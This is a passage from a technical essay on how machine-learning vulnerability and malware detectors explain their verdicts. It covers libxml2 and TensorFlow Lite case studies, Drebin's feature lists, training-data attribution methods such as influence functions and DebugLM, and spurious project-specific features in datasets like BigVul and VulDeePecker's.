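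Highlighted lines also leave out the condition that triggers the flaw. Every line in the listing works correctly with a string of ordinary length, and a highlight on `len++` doesn't show that the string has to be enormous. The same highlight would fit a different flaw just as well, such as a missing zero byte at the end of the string, which would make the loop run on into other memory. ReVeal stops flagging the code when Ganz and colleagues remove lines 6 and 8, so SmoothGrad found something that the detector used. But this doesn't show which of the two flaws an auditor should look for, or whether the detector responded to either.

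Finally, the flaw is partly a missing check. The developers fixed it by adding a test after line 23 that returns early if `size` is negative, so before the fix there was nothing at that point to highlight. The function already rejected a negative length on line 17, but that test was on `len`, the length of the new text. Flawfinder, the rule-based tool, marks the line that crashes and warns that `len` may be unchecked. A developer who followed up this warning would find the test on line 17 and could easily dismiss a real vulnerability as a false alarm.

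The developers could have put the fix in either function. In the discussion under pjumde's bug report, *heap-buffer-overflow in xmlStrncat* (2016), David Kilzer called the test on `size` a stop-gap and wrote that the comprehensive fix was to make `xmlStrlen` return `size_t`, a type large enough for the length of any string. The maintainer, Daniel Veillard, refused because the change would break existing programs that use the library. Jumde's commit of the same name (2016) therefore put the test in `xmlStrncat` and in a sibling function, `xmlStrncatNew`. The location of the patch thus depended on compatibility as well as on where the error was. Risse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the patch and the code where the flaw took effect were in different functions for about a quarter of vulnerabilities.

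### What a function's own code can't settle

Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 functions from BigVul, Devign and the newer DiverseVul as vulnerable, and none of them could be judged from its own code. Two security researchers independently read 300 sampled functions with their patches and any CVE reports, which took more than 150 hours. They agreed 98% of the time on whether a flaw depended on something outside the function, and also recorded what it depended on.

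| What the flaw depends on | Functions (all three datasets) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another function that this one calls | 73 (48%) | A Wi-Fi driver copies data that another function supplies, and the data may be too long (CVE-2019-14816) |
| Values that callers pass in | 64 (42%) | A Kerberos login server crashes if a caller passes a null pointer (CVE-2013-6800) |
| Global variables and macros | 9 (6%) | An image library uses a fixed-size buffer unless a macro is defined (CVE-2014-8158) |
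| Type declarations | 3 (2%) | The size of a menu item decides whether a multiplication overflows (CVE-2013-0892) |
| The execution environment | 2 (1%) | The flaw needs certain conditions on the user's system, such as a particular file |

Some flaws are self-contained. For example, `flawed_strdup` writes one byte too many for every string it receives, whatever the rest of the program does. But none of the 151 sampled vulnerabilities were self-contained, so such flaws probably make up less than about 2% of the real vulnerabilities in these datasets, if the samples are representative. When a check in either the caller or the called function would have fixed the flaw, the researchers counted only the called function as vulnerable. Counting the caller instead wouldn't have made these flaws self-contained, because judging the caller would have required knowing what the called function does.

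The same problem affects functions labelled safe. Risse and colleagues sampled 90 of these and, for 82 of them, managed to invent a program in which the function would cause a vulnerability. For example, `HTTP_Clone` from the Varnish web cache copies fields from one structure to another, and crashes if a caller passes a null pointer. The test is lenient, since many C functions fail when given a null pointer and the researchers could invent the caller, but it shows that code with the same weakness can appear under both labels.

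This limits every explanation that uses only the function. Take a function in TensorFlow Lite that divides by its argument `num_splits` and crashes if the argument is zero (CVE-2021-29599). Let x be the function and c the rest of the program, and let V(x, c) be 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it isn't. In program c₀ every caller rejects zero, and in program c₁ one caller lets it through. Then

$$V(x, c_0) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad V(x, c_1) = 1,$$

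but the detector computes f(x) and the explanation method works from x and f, so neither receives c. The verdict and the heatmap are the same for both programs. (Methods that sample at random vary from run to run, but not because of the callers.) A more faithful attribution method can't help here, because the detector never had the missing information.

A function-level score can still help an auditor decide what to read first. If functions that divide by an unchecked argument are vulnerable more often than others, it makes sense to rank them higher. The highlight on the division then gives the auditor a reason to check the callers, which determine whether there is a flaw.

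If the function's code can't settle the question, something else must explain the high scores of published detectors. Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, using only the count of each word in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | F1 score, best published detector | F1 score, word counts only |
|---|---|---|
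| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Word counts are the same whether a function frees a buffer before its last use, which is a vulnerability, or after it, which is correct. A classifier that sees only these counts can't have found the flaws in BigVul by following what the code does, yet it comes within 0.10 of the best detector. Risse and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that the published detectors use the same shortcut, and the low score on DiverseVul suggests that the shortcut is weaker in some datasets. But a good score on BigVul or Devign doesn't justify assuming that the highlighted lines come from a correct analysis of the flaw.

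The detector can be given the missing context as an inter-procedural slice, which collects the statements that affect a chosen computation across several functions. Thirteen of the 81 papers in the survey by Risse and colleagues do this. In principle a slice can contain everything needed to trigger the flaw, but someone first has to choose the suspicious statement to build it around, which is already part of the detection. Risse and colleagues also suggest having the model produce the condition under which the function would be vulnerable, for example by generating a program that calls it. For the TensorFlow Lite function, the condition would be that `num_splits` can be zero, which an auditor can check against the real callers.

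The second suggestion changes the form of the explanation, which a larger input alone doesn't do. A detector that took all of libxml2 as input and returned a ranked list of lines would still leave out the order, the condition and the missing test.

### Explaining a whole app with a list of features

Malware detectors often judge a whole application at once, and their explanations can be coarser still. A well-known example is Drebin, which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *DREBIN*, designed to run on an Android phone. It collects eight kinds of text feature. Four come from the app's manifest, a file that declares what the app needs: hardware, permissions, named components, and the system events it listens for. The other four come from the app's code: restricted API calls, the permissions these calls actually use, API calls that are common in malware, and network addresses. (An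 API call is a request to the operating system or a library, for example to send a text message.)

The detector is a linear model. It learns a weight w for each of roughly 545,000 features and adds up the weights of those present in the app:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s.$$

Drebin reports malware if the total weight of an app's features exceeds a threshold. In tests it found 94% of the malicious apps and raised false alarms on 1% of the benign ones. It explains a detection by inserting the features with the largest weights into ready-made sentences about what the app uses or requests.

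In one respect these explanations are better than any available for a neural detector, because removing a feature lowers the total by exactly its weight, whatever else the app contains. Occlusion and Shapley values would therefore both give that weight. The explanations are coarse because the features record only that something is present in the app, not where it is, how often it occurs or what it connects to.

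The malware family FakeInstaller hides in copies of popular apps and sends expensive text messages to premium services that its authors own. Its five strongest features, averaged over the family, are:

- the API call `sendSMS` (1.12)
- the permission to send text messages (0.84)
- telephony hardware (0.57)
- the API call `sendTextMessage` (0.52)
- the permission to read the phone's state (0.50)

The list fits the malware family, but it would also fit a legitimate messaging app. An analyst needs to know whether the app sends messages to a premium number without asking the user, and no feature in the list shows this. Arp and colleagues found that most of Drebin's false alarms were apps that send text messages and access sensitive data. They suggest that users read the explanation and decide whether the app needs those functions. The five entries are also weaker evidence than they seem, because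 four of them concern text messages or telephony, and the hardware entry appears automatically when an app requests permission to use text messages.

The order of operations also matters. An app that reads the contact list and then opens a network connection may be sending the contacts away, while one that closes its connection before reading them is less suspicious, yet both can have the same Drebin features. *Pinpointing Mobile Malware Using Code Analysis* (2016) describes MassDroid, a detector designed to recover this information. It uses the number of security-relevant operations in an app, and which of them happen before others, to distinguish malicious apps from benign ones.

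Arp and colleagues averaged the weights over each family, which gives one list per family but hides differences between its members. *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* (Daoudi, Allix and colleagues, 2021) compared the top-five feature lists of individual apps in ten large families. If every app in a family had the same explanation, the family's lists would contain only five distinct features. The 98 apps of the fakeinst family had 48, and the 27 apps of the kmin family had 11. Some families were more consistent, such as batterydoctor, whose 30 apps had nine distinct features and mostly lists that overlapped heavily.

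Malware authors often insert the same malicious code into different host apps, and each host's own features can then push other features out of the top five. The lists for two such apps can therefore differ without either being wrong, but an analyst who received both might not realise that the apps contained the same malicious code.

Daoudi and colleagues also criticise Drebin's cut-off at five features. The number of features with positive weights ranged from four to more than a hundred per app. Suppose an app has five features with a weight of 0.5 and 95 with a weight of 0.1. The top five contribute 2.5 to the total and the others contribute 9.5, so the explanation leaves out most of the reason for the verdict. Drebin could fix part of this by showing each feature's share of the total, which is easy to calculate for a linear model.

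### What code snippets add

MsDroid, an Android malware detector that He and colleagues published in 2022, explains its verdicts with code snippets instead. According to *MASKDROID* (2024), which presents a later detector built on the same graphs, MsDroid makes these snippets from the app's call graph, in which an edge shows that one function calls another. It finds the calls to sensitive APIs and cuts out the part of the graph around each one. The app becomes a collection of these subgraphs, with information about each function's opcodes (the types of basic instruction it contains) and the permissions it requires. The reasoning is that a small part of the code usually carries out the harmful behaviour and has to call sensitive APIs to do it.

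For an app like FakeInstaller, a snippet around `sendTextMessage` could show which function sends the message and which functions call it. If the callers belong to the app's start-up code rather than to a "Send" button, the analyst learns something that Drebin's list can't show. The snippet also gives the analyst a place to start reading.

A snippet still omits much of what would establish malice. A call edge shows that one function calls another, but not under what condition, in what order relative to other calls, or with what values. The opcodes show that a function passes arguments, but not what they contain, such as a phone number. Harmful code that isn't close to any sensitive API call falls outside every snippet. Tegegn and Rubin (2025), in *Reliable and Interpretable Android Malware Detection at Scale*, accept that Drebin's features are readable but object that they ignore much of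 what an app does. They consider the explanations of MsDroid and several other tools too coarse, because these tools merge low-level details into larger units. They propose discarding the functions that malicious and benign apps share, then classifying the app from a graph of the remaining functions, so that an analyst can trace the verdict to particular functions. Ipek and Sen (2025), in *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention*, also look for smaller units, using attention in a graph network to locate malicious snippets among an app's API calls.

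The best argument for snippets is that they save people from reading a lot of code. Tegegn and Rubin put the average Android app at around 30,000 functions, so an explanation that picks out the right twenty is valuable even if it proves nothing about them. Ganz and colleagues found a similar benefit for vulnerabilities when they used highlighted lines to guide a fuzzer, a program that looks for crashes by running code on generated inputs. Guided by the lines SmoothGrad highlighted for Devign, the fuzzer reproduced six known crashes about two to five times as fast as an unguided one. It reproduced a seventh in three and a half hours, while the unguided fuzzer needed more than 24 hours. Some of this gain may come just from aiming at the right function.

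Subgraphs also keep some of the connections between statements, unlike separate lines. IVDetect's explanations, for example, include the data and control dependencies between the selected statements. In `xmlStrncat`, a data-flow edge from line 23 to line 26 would lead an auditor from the allocation back to the call that supplied `size`. The auditor would then have to open `xmlStrlen`, notice that it counts in an `int`, and ask whether an XML document can contain a string long enough to overflow it.

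## Why explanations do not show where a verdict came from

Suppose a detector gives `flawed_strdup` a score of 0.93 and the heatmap highlights `malloc(strlen(input))` on line 3. The heatmap marks the right line but doesn't show where the verdict came from. To trace that, an auditor also needs records of the program facts that make line 3 a flaw, the training examples that led the detector to respond to it, and the method and settings that produced the scores.

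### What each record would let an auditor check

| Missing record | What it would contain for this alert | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Program facts | `strlen(input)` doesn't count the zero byte, its value goes unchanged into `malloc`, and `strcpy` writes one byte more | Whether the flaw is real, without relying on the detector |
| Training examples | The functions that did most to raise the score | Whether they contain the same flaw or just share something incidental, and whether their labels are right |
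| Method and settings | Detector version, attribution method, baseline, rule for turning token scores into line scores | Whether a rerun gives the same highlight, and whether another reasonable baseline does too |

One kind of record can't replace another. A static analysis tool could trace the path from `strlen` to `malloc` and confirm the flaw, but the detector may never have used that path. If the influential training examples are ordinary functions that call `malloc`, the heatmap marked the right line by luck, and the detector will probably flag the repaired version too. The settings also matter, since changing the width alone could move a feature's score between 0.1 and 0.4 in the earlier LIME example.

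The settings are the easiest to record, because the tool already has them when it runs. Program facts require a separate analysis of the code. The training examples are the hardest to recover. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, notes that a language model's parameters don't link back to its training data by default. A detector the size of CodeBERT consists of 125 million numbers, with no record of which training example changed which number. Someone has to record that connection during training or estimate it afterwards.

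### Estimating the influence of one training example

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a model's output. The direct way to measure this effect is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. For BigVul, that would take about 265,000 retrainings. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the estimate as

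$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z).$$

- z is a training example, and z′ is the case to explain (here, `flawed_strdup` with the label "vulnerable").
- θ* is the set of trained parameters.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly the detector's output fits a label.
- ∇L is the gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each parameter.
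- H is the Hessian, the curvature of the average training loss. It measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from θ*.

Each training example pulls the parameters in the direction that would reduce its own loss. At the end of training these pulls cancel out. Removing z upsets the balance, and the parameters settle somewhere slightly different. They move further where the loss is flat than where it is steep, which is why the formula divides by the curvature. The product of H⁻¹ and the gradient for z, divided by the number of training examples, estimates this shift. Multiplying by the gradient for z′ converts the shift into a change in the loss on z′. A positive score means that the loss would rise without z, so z supported the verdict. (Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign, because it measures the effect of giving z more weight.)

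Suppose a detector adds a weight a to a function's score if its name contains `flawed` and a weight b if its code calls `strcpy`. The training set has 100 functions, none with both features. Ten have `flawed` in the name, and six of these are labeled "vulnerable". The other 90 call `strcpy`, and 27 of these are labeled "vulnerable". With the loss ½(score − label)², training gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, so a function named `flawed_strdup` that calls `strcpy` scores 0.9.

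1. The output for `flawed_strdup` is 0.1 below its label of 1, so its gradient is (−0.1, −0.1).
2. A vulnerable training function with `flawed` in its name has the gradient (0.6 − 1, 0) = (−0.4, 0).
3. A vulnerable training function that calls `strcpy` has the gradient (0, 0.3 − 1) = (0, −0.7).
4. Ten of the 100 functions depend on a and 90 on b, so the curvature is 0.1 for a and 0.9 for b.
5. The influence of the `flawed` function is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 0.4. The influence of the `strcpy` function is 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.08.

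Dividing by 100 gives the predicted increase in loss from deleting one function, which is 0.0040 for `flawed` and 0.0008 for `strcpy`. Retraining without the function increases the loss by 0.0054 and 0.0008, respectively. The estimate is a little low for `flawed`, but it ranks the two correctly. An auditor who opened the six top-ranked functions could see that they share a word in their names.

The formula estimates the effect of one deletion at a time, which can hide the effect of deleting a group. Deleting all six vulnerable `flawed` functions would lower a to 0 and the detector's output from 0.9 to 0.3. The loss would rise by 0.24, ten times the sum of the six separate estimates. Each function looks unimportant on its own because the detector can learn the same association from the other five.

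### Why the estimate is rough for large models

In this example, H is a table of four numbers. For a detector with 125 million parameters it would have about 16 quadrillion entries, far too many to invert, so researchers approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three approximations:

- GradSim ignores curvature and just compares gradients. In the example above, multiplying the gradients without H gives 0.04 for the `flawed` function and 0.07 for the `strcpy` function, which is the wrong order. Scaling all gradients to the same length first, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, gives a tie.
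- TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients.
- K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer with a product of two smaller matrices.

Such shortcuts make the calculation possible at scale. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, mentions influence functions for models of up to 52 billion parameters. But the formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, with positive curvature in every direction, and neural networks usually don't meet these conditions. Damping, a common remedy, adds a constant to the curvature so that the inverse exists, but this changes what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for neural networks approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the effect of changing an example's weight while keeping the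 model close to its current predictions and parameters. It differs from the effect of retraining without the example, which itself varies from run to run.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions rank highly the training sentences from which a model learned a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns. To confirm that the property was learned from those sentences, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus with all of those sentences removed. In GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property, and the kind and amount of relevance varied with the setting. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. An auditor should therefore treat a top-ranked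 example as a lead to check.

The formula is even less reliable when a model is trained in several stages. It has only one loss and one set of final parameters, but pretraining has its own task, such as predicting hidden tokens, and so its own loss. After fine-tuning, the pulls of the pretraining examples no longer cancel out, so the reasoning behind the formula doesn't hold for them. Influence can also change within a stage. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the examples that move a model most towards its final parameters change during pretraining. A score computed from the finished model can therefore miss an example that mattered early on.

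### Recording influence during training

Recording gradients during training would avoid some of this guesswork, but developers of large code models typically don't keep them (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026, *Beware What You Autocomplete*). *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) presents a tool that saves a compressed gradient for each training example during training and can link it to the source file. The tool added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion, compared with 10.7% and 27.0% for the fastest configuration of LogIX, an existing tool.

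To measure accuracy, Nautival retrained a small transformer on random subsets of its data and correlated the predicted effects with the real ones. Traceprop and LogIX both reached correlations of about 0.64. On a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, no method exceeded about 0.07, which was indistinguishable from noise. Nautival attributes this to the model already having most of the features it needed and barely depending on any single fine-tuning example. LineVul is also a fine-tuned model of about this size, so the same could happen there, although it probably learned less about vulnerabilities in pretraining than a model learns about sentiment from ordinary text.

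Nautival used gradient-based attribution to find mislabelled examples, but the method did no better than ranking examples by the length of their gradients. This matters for datasets such as BigVul, where many labels are wrong.

Attributing a verdict to training data also requires a record of the settings used, because they can change the result. Changing only LogIX's initialisation raised its correlation from 0.59 to 0.63, and tuning the damping closed most of the gap. Traceprop records only the training stages during which it runs, so a team that fine-tunes a public model would have no record of the model's pretraining.

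### DebugLM: training a model to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, object that influence scores are expensive and can become unstable when the objective and the data change between stages. Their system, DebugLM, trains a language model to report its own sources. Each dataset gets a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model then trains on every question and answer in two forms: once as they are, and once with a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The total loss is

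$$L = L_{\text{std}} + \beta L_{\text{debug}},$$

where the two terms are the losses on the plain and tagged versions, and β sets the balance between them. In normal use the model just answers. If a developer puts the debug marker in front of a question, it also outputs a tag.

Mo and colleagues tested this on two models with eight billion parameters. They first instruction-tuned the models on four datasets, which covered fictional authors, medical questions, common misconceptions and harmful requests. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On held-out questions, the models identified the right dataset 95.9% and 95.7% of the time, averaged over the five datasets. However, a separate one-billion-parameter classifier, trained to sort responses by dataset, reached 98.0% and 98.6%.

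The classifier's success makes the tags hard to interpret. The classifier has no access to the larger model's parameters, so it must recognise what each dataset's material looks like. The larger model could learn its tags in the same way. A tag would then identify the dataset that an answer resembles, which may not be the one that caused it.

Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect more than surface style. They turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. DebugLM still named the right dataset most of the time, while the external methods' accuracy fell sharply, in one case to nearly 0%. But DebugLM could still use the question, whose topic can reveal the dataset. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without one dataset and check whether the answers that change are the ones it had tagged with that dataset.

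Tags can mark smaller groups of data than whole datasets. DebugLM also outperformed the external methods with 199 tags for individual authors and with 14 tags for categories of harm. For questions that drew on two sources, it found both more than 99% of the time, but the test was lenient because each tag only had to appear in at least one of ten sampled outputs.

Developers must add the tags during training, so DebugLM can't explain an existing model. Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources, and warn that someone could fine-tune a model to output false tags. None of their five main datasets is a code corpus. For a vulnerability detector, one tag per software project might be a useful level of detail, but developers copy code between projects, so the sources would overlap.

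### SourceTracker: searching the corpus for similar code

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, search a model's training corpus rather than examine the model itself. Their method is for code written by a language model, which may have copied someone's work without credit. An auditor could also use such a search to find training functions that resemble a flagged one.

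The search first uses SourceTracker, an encoder with 300 million parameters, to convert the fragment into a vector of 1,024 numbers and retrieve the 100 corpus snippets with the closest vectors. Winnowing, an older plagiarism-detection method, then reranks these snippets. It computes hashes (short numerical fingerprints) of overlapping five-character sequences, keeps a selection of them, and measures how many the fragment and each candidate share. Winnowing alone takes time proportional to the size of the corpus, while the time for the vector search grows only with the logarithm of that size.

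Gurioli and colleagues trained and tested the system on ten million snippets from The Stack v2, the open dataset behind StarCoder2. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank for a search among 100,000 snippets. A query scores 100% if its true source comes first, 50% if it comes second, and so on.

| Fragment length in tokens | 7 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourceTracker alone | 5.5% | 21.9% | 53.8% | 81.2% | 90.5% | 98.8% |
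| Winnowing alone | 20.4% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 84.2% | 91.3% | 97.8% |
| Both steps | 10.5% | 35.0% | 68.9% | 89.6% | 95.4% | 99.3% |

A 60-token fragment is about six lines long, roughly the length of `flawed_strdup`, so the search works well on code the size of a small function. But Gurioli and colleagues cut these fragments from the corpus and renamed some identifiers in about half of the tests, so every query had a known source. Code written by a model may instead draw on many sources or have no identifiable source.

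Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the training example influenced the output. If a model wrote `flawed_strdup`, the search might return dozens of functions that allocate `strlen(input)` bytes and then call `strcpy`, because this is a common mistake. Deleting the closest match and retraining would probably change nothing, since the others would remain. Searching a corpus the model wasn't trained on might return equally good matches. An influential example can also look different from the output. In the two-weight detector, the functions with `flawed` in their names raised the score whatever the rest of their code did. Gurioli and colleagues note that their system doesn't establish that a similarity results from memorisation.

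The search also requires access to the corpus. Files in The Stack v2 carry permanent identifiers that lead to their repositories and version histories, so an auditor can trace a match to an author. Most commercial models offer nothing comparable, and Hohensinner and colleagues note that major developers keep the origins of their training data secret. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but an auditor cannot search a summary for a matching function. Influence functions also require the training data, because they use the gradient of each training example. Detectors trained on BigVul or Devign are easier to examine because the labelled data are public.

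### When attribution methods disagree

If different methods identified the same training examples, an auditor could worry less about the weaknesses of each. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from separate embedding models, or overlap in wording. They fine-tuned seven models of up to eight billion parameters on each of five datasets, one of them for coding, and used every method to score 1,000 documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

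Methods from different families barely agreed. One test used a method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between embedding and word-overlap methods.

Rankings from influence functions and plain gradient similarity, two methods in the same family, had almost no correlation on average, yet each method predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that both methods keep the same information about which documents matter more. But their test fits a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight reverses the order, so a method that ranked every document in the opposite order would pass perfectly. Rankings that match for some queries and are reversed for others would explain both findings. A reversal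 is serious for an auditor because it swaps the examples that supported a verdict with those that counted against it.

A claim that a certain training function caused a verdict therefore means little without the name of the attribution method. Agreement between two gradient-based methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both start from the same gradients. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method gives a convenient answer. Their comparison doesn't show which method is right, because it measures agreement and not the effect of removing documents. It also covers only text generation, and they note that results may differ for simpler classification tasks, which would include most vulnerability detection.

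### Changing the data and retraining

Retraining on different data gives more direct evidence, though usually about a whole dataset. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit, a static analysis tool for security problems, on 113,811 Python functions from a public dataset. Bandit flagged 6,965, about 6%. Xia and Alalfi then fine-tuned the code model CodeT5 twice with the same settings, once on all the functions and once on the 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged. They asked both models to write code for five tasks where insecure solutions are common.

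| Task | Model trained on all functions | Model trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | Incorrect, security not assessable | Incorrect, security not assessable |
| Look up a user in a database | Fixable, open to SQL injection | Fixable, secure |
| Run a shell command | Incorrect, security not assessable | Incorrect, security not assessable |
| Evaluate an expression | Incorrect, security not assessable | Incorrect, security not assessable |
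| Load data from a file | Correct, secure | Correct, secure |

The two models' code differed in security on only one task. The model trained on all the data put the username directly into the database query, which lets an attacker insert commands. The other model used placeholders, which prevent this, although its query repeated the same condition many times and needed repair. Each model gave the same output all three times it received a prompt, so the comparison is based on five distinct outputs per model. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak but supportive.

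Unlike similarity search, the experiment still tests causation, because Xia and Alalfi changed the training data and observed the result. But they removed all 6,965 functions together, so the experiment can't show which of them led the model to build queries unsafely, or whether any single one mattered. The filtered dataset was also smaller. Removing 6,965 random functions instead would show whether size alone made a difference, and repeating each training run would show how much the output varies by chance.

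*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on language models for code and reports that few studies make such controlled comparisons, isolating one property of a dataset while keeping the model and the way it generates code the same. The same design could test whether a vulnerability detector relies on the word `flawed`. A researcher could retrain the detector without the functions that have this word in their names, then score `flawed_strdup` again. For the two-weight detector, the score would fall from 0.9 to 0.3, although the function would still be missing the byte.

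## How spurious features enter detectors and their explanations

A detector learns to rely on a word such as `flawed` if the word helps it predict the labels in its training data. Training doesn't distinguish a property that makes code vulnerable from one that merely accompanies vulnerable code. As *VISION* (2025) notes, spurious correlations come from coincidence or from a confounding variable, which influences both the feature and the label. In vulnerability datasets, the software project is a confounding variable because it influences both how developers name and format their code and how much of that code is labeled "vulnerable".

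### How training rewards project style

The share of vulnerable code varies widely between projects. *Featherweight Assisted Vulnerability Discovery* (Binkley, Moonen and Isaacman, 2022) uses a dataset from earlier work in which 75 of the 597 function names in the image library LibTIFF (12.6%) belong to vulnerable functions, compared with 26 of 6,748 (0.4%) in the chat library Pidgin.

Suppose a training set consists of just these two projects, and the detector can tell them apart because LibTIFF's function names start with `TIFF`. The usual training loss for one function is −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. If a share q of the functions is vulnerable and the detector returns q for all of them, the average loss is

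$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

1. A detector that ignores both the project and the code does best by returning 1.4% for every function, the overall share. Its average loss is H(0.014) ≈ 0.073.
2. A detector that recognises the project returns 12.6% for LibTIFF and 0.4% for Pidgin. LibTIFF supplies 8.1% of the functions, so the average loss is 0.081 × H(0.126) + 0.919 × H(0.004) ≈ 0.054.

A detector that recognises the prefix cuts its loss by about a quarter without learning anything about flaws. Training would therefore strengthen its response to the prefix and to any other feature that identifies the project, such as brace style or helper function names.

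The prefix can then determine whether the detector flags a function. Suppose the function contains a risky-looking call that multiplies the odds of a vulnerability by ten. In LibTIFF this raises the probability from 12.6% to 59%, and in Pidgin from 0.4% to 3.7%. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the detector flags the call in LibTIFF but not in Pidgin. Relying on the prefix may be sensible within these two projects, but it could cause serious errors in a third.

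A function's name can be evidence that the function is vulnerable. Binkley and colleagues give `read` and `input` as examples of words common in the names of functions that accept user input, and such functions are often vulnerable. An auditor could reasonably use these words to decide what to read first. They are still spurious features, because renaming the function removes the word without fixing the flaw.

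Binkley and colleagues studied LAVDNN, a neural network whose only input is a function's name. They found that the individual words in the name account for a significant part of its performance, and that words help most within a single project, where developers share a vocabulary. LAVDNN's developers had reported an F2 score, which weights recall more heavily than F1 does, of 0.910 for C and C++. On independently labelled functions, Binkley and colleagues measured 0.292 for LibTIFF and 0.083 for FFmpeg. Detectors that take the whole function as input can depend on names too. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which renaming the variables in a function with a memory leak lowered CodeBERT's score from 0.95 to 0.23.

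Most tests hide this dependence because they split functions at random, so the same projects appear in the training and test data. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained several detectors on BigVul and tested them on functions from projects in the training data and from new projects. F1 scores were lower on the new projects, by 0.11 on average and 0.32 in the worst case. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned project-specific style, language features or naming conventions. Some of the gap may instead come from relevant knowledge that doesn't transfer, such as how one project's own memory functions work.

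More varied training data didn't help most models generalize to new projects. Steenhoek and colleagues trained six models on 76,000 functions from Chrome, and separately on the same number from about 50 other projects, then tested them on projects in neither set. Five of the six had a higher median F1 score after training on Chrome alone.

The code representations that detectors use don't make flaws easy to find either. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) examined CodeBERT's vectors and graph-based features before any classifier was trained on them. Neither separated vulnerable from safe code clearly and consistently, and the results varied with the dataset and the kind of flaw. A classifier therefore learns from features that mix signs of vulnerability with other characteristics of the code.

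### What VulDeePecker learned from its dataset

Spurious features can also come from how researchers build and process a dataset. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) examined VulDeePecker, an early neural detector, and its training data. They used 39,757 code snippets related to buffer errors, 26% of them labeled "vulnerable". While reading a sample by hand, they noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur under only one label, so they counted those sizes across the dataset.

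| Size of the character buffer | Occurrences | Share in safe snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

Since 74% of all snippets are safe, buffer sizes of 3 and 100 are of little use for predicting the label. Snippets with a 32-byte buffer are almost always labeled safe, although that size does nothing to prevent an overflow. But the sizes 32, 128 and 1,024 together occur only 242 times, so they can't explain most of the detector's performance.

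Arp and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which tokens VulDeePecker relied on. The method works backwards through the network, dividing its output into a share for each token. They then counted how often each token was among the ten highest-scoring in a training snippet. The placeholder `INT1` was in the top ten for 70.8% of snippets, an opening bracket for 61.1% and an asterisk for 47.2%. Brackets and commas are common in both safe and vulnerable code, and the numbered `INT` placeholders often stand for buffer sizes. Arp and colleagues conclude that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artefacts.

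The token counts alone are weak evidence for this because they don't correct for how common each token is. A bracket that occurs in nearly every snippet has many chances to reach the top ten. The placeholders are also ambiguous. VulDeePecker's preprocessing turns `char source[10+1]` into `char VAR1[INT0+INT1]`. Here `INT1` stands for the extra byte that a string needs, but in another snippet it could stand for a buffer size.

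A comparison with a simpler model gives better evidence. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on runs of up to three tokens, without their positions in the snippet. With false alarms on 2.9% of safe snippets, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable ones, while VulDeePecker found 81.8% with 18 times as many parameters. VulDeePecker was designed to use the order of the whole sequence, but classifying this dataset evidently doesn't require that order.

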